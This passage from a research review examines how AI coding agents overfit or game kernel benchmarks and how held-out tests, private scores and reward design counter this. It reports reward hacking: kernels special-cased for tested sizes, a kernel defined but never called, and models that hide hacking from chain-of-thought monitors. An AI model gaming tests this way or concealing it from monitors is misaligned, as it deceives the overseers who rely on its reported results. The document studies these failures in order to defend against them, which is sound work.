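Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis. An analyst tests an idea on some data, uses the result to choose the next idea, and tests that on the same data. Gallego builds on several earlier papers, including *The reusable holdout* by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015). This work showed that held-out data loses its statistical guarantees when reused this way, and proposed methods to restore them.

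Gallego applies the idea to search loops. Suppose engineers draw *N* test configurations at random from all the ones they care about, and measure every version of a kernel on those same *N*. A kernel's measured score is its average on them, and its true score is its average over all possible configurations. With probability at least 1 − *β*, no version's measured score exceeds its true score by more than

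*r* = *B* · √(((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/*β*)) / 2*N*)

Here *B* is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, *k* is the total feedback the agent receives, in bits, and *β* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. A loop that reveals only whether each new version beat the old one adds one bit to *k* per round.

The formula comes from counting the programs the agent could submit. Each yes-or-no answer can send the agent in only two directions, so *k* answers lead to at most 2^(*k*+1) programs. The margin *r* has to be wide enough that luck is unlikely to have inflated any of their scores by more than *r*.

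Gallego works through a case with ten rounds, one bit per round, three configurations and a *β* of 5%. The margin is 1.33*B*, which makes the guarantee worthless because no score can be wrong by more than *B*. Narrowing the margin to 0.1*B* would take about 530 configurations. His real loop also reported the speed on each configuration, which he counts as 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that much feedback, a margin of 0.1*B* would take about 67,000 configurations.

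A score can be right even when the margin is wide. The formula covers the worst possible agent, and most of the kernels that got faster in Gallego's searches were still faster on the hidden configuration.

Keeping a test hidden doesn't make up for its small size either. By the standard inequality behind Gallego's proof, testing even a single finished kernel that had no feedback from the test takes about 150 configurations for a margin of 0.1*B*. A single hidden configuration, as in his study, can expose a failure, but passing it is weak evidence that the gain holds in all the others.

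### Programs that recognize the test

Gallego also proves that an agent can inflate its score at nearly the rate the formula allows if its programs can detect which configuration they are running on.

Suppose there are 12 equally common types of configuration, and the engineers' test set contains 48 configurations. By chance, some types will appear in the set more often than others. The agent sorts the types into six pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that beats a reference program on one type and loses to it by the same margin on the other. If the program scores higher than the reference overall, the first type is more common in the test set, and if it scores lower, the second type is.

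After six comparisons, the agent writes a program that is fast on the more common type in each pair and slow on the other. Its true score is the same as the reference program's. But in Gallego's simulations, its measured score was about 14 points too high on a 100-point scale, assuming a program can raise or lower its score on any configuration by up to 50 points.

The task is even easier with a real kernel, because the code must read its settings to run and can therefore always distinguish between configurations. The test set is also small and fixed, and the feedback includes the speed on each configuration, so the agent doesn't have to work out which types are common.

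Gallego later scored each successive best kernel from three of his searches on the hidden configuration. The measured and hidden scores behaved similarly until a kernel tuned to the tested settings became the new best. After that, the measured score kept rising, while the hidden score fell below the starting kernel's or the output became wrong.

### Conditions an agent can't guess

Special cases stop paying off when the agent can't predict the test conditions. Gallego compares it to a lottery, where a handful of tickets is almost worthless against a billion equally likely numbers. If a program treats at most *L* named configurations differently, the average inflation of its score is at most

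2*σL*√(*μ*/*N*)

where *σ* is the most that a special case can change the score on one configuration, and *μ* is the probability of the likeliest configuration.

In the Kyber task, only a few moduli are in standard use, so a model can write a fast path for each, even without knowing which one the hidden test uses. A size drawn from about 100,000 possibilities is much harder to guess. With 2,048 test configurations and 128 special cases, the formula limits the inflation to 0.018*σ*. Gallego's simulated attack achieved about 0.14*σ* when the agent could list every type of configuration in advance.

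Engineers can strengthen a held-out test by choosing input sizes that agents are unlikely to have written special code for. Two of Gallego's hidden tests used grids with sides of 192 and 1,536, which are not powers of two. These tests caught kernels by GPT-5.5 that had special paths for powers of two, such as 256 and 1,024.

Unpredictable values don't stop every kind of overfitting. A program can sort sizes into ranges instead of naming individual sizes, for example by using one method below 1,000 and another above. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, using ranges inflated the score about 47 times as much as naming individual values did. Random sizes also wouldn't have caught the Gemini kernel that relied on evenly spread data. Engineers have to change the data's distribution to find such problems. They could also draw new conditions for every round, but Gallego leaves this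 to later work.

### Giving agents tests like the hidden ones

One compromise is to keep the hidden tests secret but give agents similar ones. Zhao and colleagues tried this on several *SpecBench* tasks. In the standard setup, each visible test covers one feature. A second setup added visible tests that combine features, and a third added combined tests about as hard as the hidden ones. The hidden tests were the same in all three setups.

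The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that extra tests help when an agent can make features work together but has no incentive to. They think the compiler got worse because its parts depend closely on one another and the larger set of tests imposed conflicting requirements on them.

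The change in the gap between visible and hidden scores doesn't show how much the programs improved. The visible tests got harder, so the visible score could have fallen, and that alone would narrow the gap. If the database's visible score fell from 100% to 74% and its hidden score stayed at 65%, the gap would shrink from 35 points to 9 without any improvement in the database. The compiler's gap could grow only if its hidden score fell or its visible score rose. Publishing both scores for each setup would show which of them changed.

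The same approach is easy to apply to kernels. Engineers could let an agent time its code at many sizes, or inside one real model, and reserve other sizes and another model for the final check.

### Selecting agents on private scores

Srikanth and colleagues used one score to guide agents and another to select them. Their system, AIDE², improves a research agent by repeatedly rewriting its code. Each version of the agent works on a set of tasks and sees only a public score. When it finishes, the system scores its solutions on private data and averages the results into a grade. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it gets a higher grade.

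An agent working on a task can't fit its solution to the private data. But a second agent, which proposes the rewrites, sees the grades of earlier versions, so it can still optimize for the private score. In the main run, it proposed 99 rewrites over eight days. The system accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

Across three runs, about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score. A loop that used only the public score might have accepted them, but they weren't necessarily hacks. The current agent always has the highest private grade so far, which is partly luck. An equally good rewrite will therefore usually get a lower private grade, but it could still beat the current agent on the public score. Several of the rejected rewrites missed by less than 0.01, which Srikanth and colleagues consider within the noise.

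The stronger evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent after 47 steps | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
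| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

(Higher is better, and the ranges are one standard error.)

The final agent beat the starting one on all four benchmarks, so selecting on the private grade produced improvements that carried over to new tasks. Three of the benchmarks resemble the tasks used for selection. The fourth, weather forecasting, doesn't, but it has only one task, which each agent attempted three times. ALE-Bench is the only benchmark where the final agent's lead over the human-built agent is far larger than the uncertainty. It is also the only one where the last two accepted rewrites, which came after step 47, clearly improved the score.

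One change shows how a private score can become a target. The scoring script for one task failed every test case if any single case failed, and the final agent's code includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the faulty test instead of exploiting it. Even so, the patch could have raised the private grade without making the agent better at research, which counts as reward hacking under a definition that ignores intent. The four outside benchmarks are useful here because the patch wouldn't have helped on them.

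The agents' hacking rate on kernels also fell, from 55% to 32%, although the selection tasks included no kernels. Selection on the private grade may have favored more careful agents. A simpler explanation is the reminder in every code-writing prompt of the final agent that the score will come from private data, together with a request for robust solutions. Srikanth and colleagues didn't test the reminder separately. If it caused most of the drop, engineers could get the same benefit by adding a sentence or two to their prompts.

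### Rewarding kernels that affect the running time

Training can also reward a model for working on the parts of a program that take the most time. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) used this kind of reward to train the small kernel-writing model later included in the *FastKernels* tests. Like Kevin, the model tended to rewrite an easy operation and leave the slow ones to PyTorch. In one answer, the new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time.

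They therefore gave each correct answer a reward of

1 + speedup + (time spent in the model's kernels / total GPU time)

with the speedup capped at 3. Incorrect answers got nothing. They also filtered the training examples by the last term, dropping every example below 30% and keeping every one above 40%. In an answer that they present as a success, the model's kernels took up 86.15% of the running time.

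They tracked the share of answers that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch on KernelBench tasks that chain several operations. This share had stopped rising after about 100 training steps. Making the training more stable didn't raise it, but the new reward and the filter did. The final 14-billion-parameter model reached 25.6%, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 26.7%. But only 1.9% of its answers were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch's compiler, compared with 3.0% for Claude. Most of these gains would shrink or vanish in a program that already used the compiler.

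The new reward is a proxy too, and it can rank answers in the wrong order. An answer whose kernels take up all of the running time but save no time scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. An answer that makes the whole task 1.5 times as fast, with kernels that take up a tenth of the running time, scores only 2.6.

The filter can discard kernels that greatly speed up the whole task. Suppose an operation takes half the running time and the model makes it 10 times as fast. The whole task then runs 1.82 times as fast, but the new kernel takes up 9% of the remaining time, so the filter drops the example. Using the operation's share of the original running time, as Amdahl's law does, would avoid this. Liu and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurred, but the model's real speedups did improve.

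Liu and colleagues used a separate check against hacking, which records whether the model's kernels run at all. One early answer defined a kernel, never called it, and skipped the real calculation whenever PyTorch was in training mode, which is the default. An answer that runs none of its own kernels is marked incorrect and gets no reward. During training, the share of hacked answers fell from about 20% to about 3%. They apparently used the same check to count the hacks, so the 3% excludes any hacks that the model had learned to get past it.

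### Penalties that hide the problem

Penalizing the signs of reward hacking can remove those signs without stopping the hacking. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had one model read an agent's written reasoning to detect reward hacking in coding tasks, which could be far more effective than monitoring only the agent's actions and outputs.

The researchers also added the monitor to the training reward. Under light optimization, this could make agents more capable and better aligned. But they warn that it also risks obfuscation, in which a model keeps hacking but stops revealing it in its reasoning.

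A full workload is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures what the code does, and an agent can't make a training run finish sooner by leaving out a comment. LLM judges are more vulnerable because they rely partly on what the agent writes. Opus's notes described its fast path for *d* = 2 as the benchmark case, which made the kernel easy to classify. If training had penalized notes like that, the model might have kept the fast path and dropped the explanation. Engineers can still use such notes to investigate a suspicious kernel, as long as the results don't feed back into training.

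### Using a full workload as the score

Some search loops, such as the one by Lee and colleagues, already test each change in a complete serving engine. If the score measures only speed, such a loop will keep code that saves time by lowering precision or skipping work, and it is more likely to find such code as it tries more versions. The score also has to include output quality, and engineers need some accuracy tests that the loop never uses.

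Another weakness is that Srikanth and colleagues' 38 kernel tests used only three kinds of model. An agent that optimized against those three could tune its kernels to their layer sizes. The gains would be real for those models but weak evidence of gains on a fourth kind.

Engineers can also make a hidden test less reliable by reusing it. If a kernel fails and the engineer starts another search, the test has helped choose the final kernel, even though the agent never saw a result. If noise gives a worthless kernel a 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten such kernels will pass about 65% of the time. Timing the winner again will usually expose a lucky measurement, but only a different workload will reveal that a kernel has been tuned to the one in the test.

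New workloads take a lot of work to build, but a running service produces new inputs every day. With a system that replays recorded requests, like Meta's ServiceLab, engineers could run the final check on requests that arrived after the agent finished its work, so the agent can't have seen them. Those requests still wouldn't cover input sizes or features that the service's users never need.
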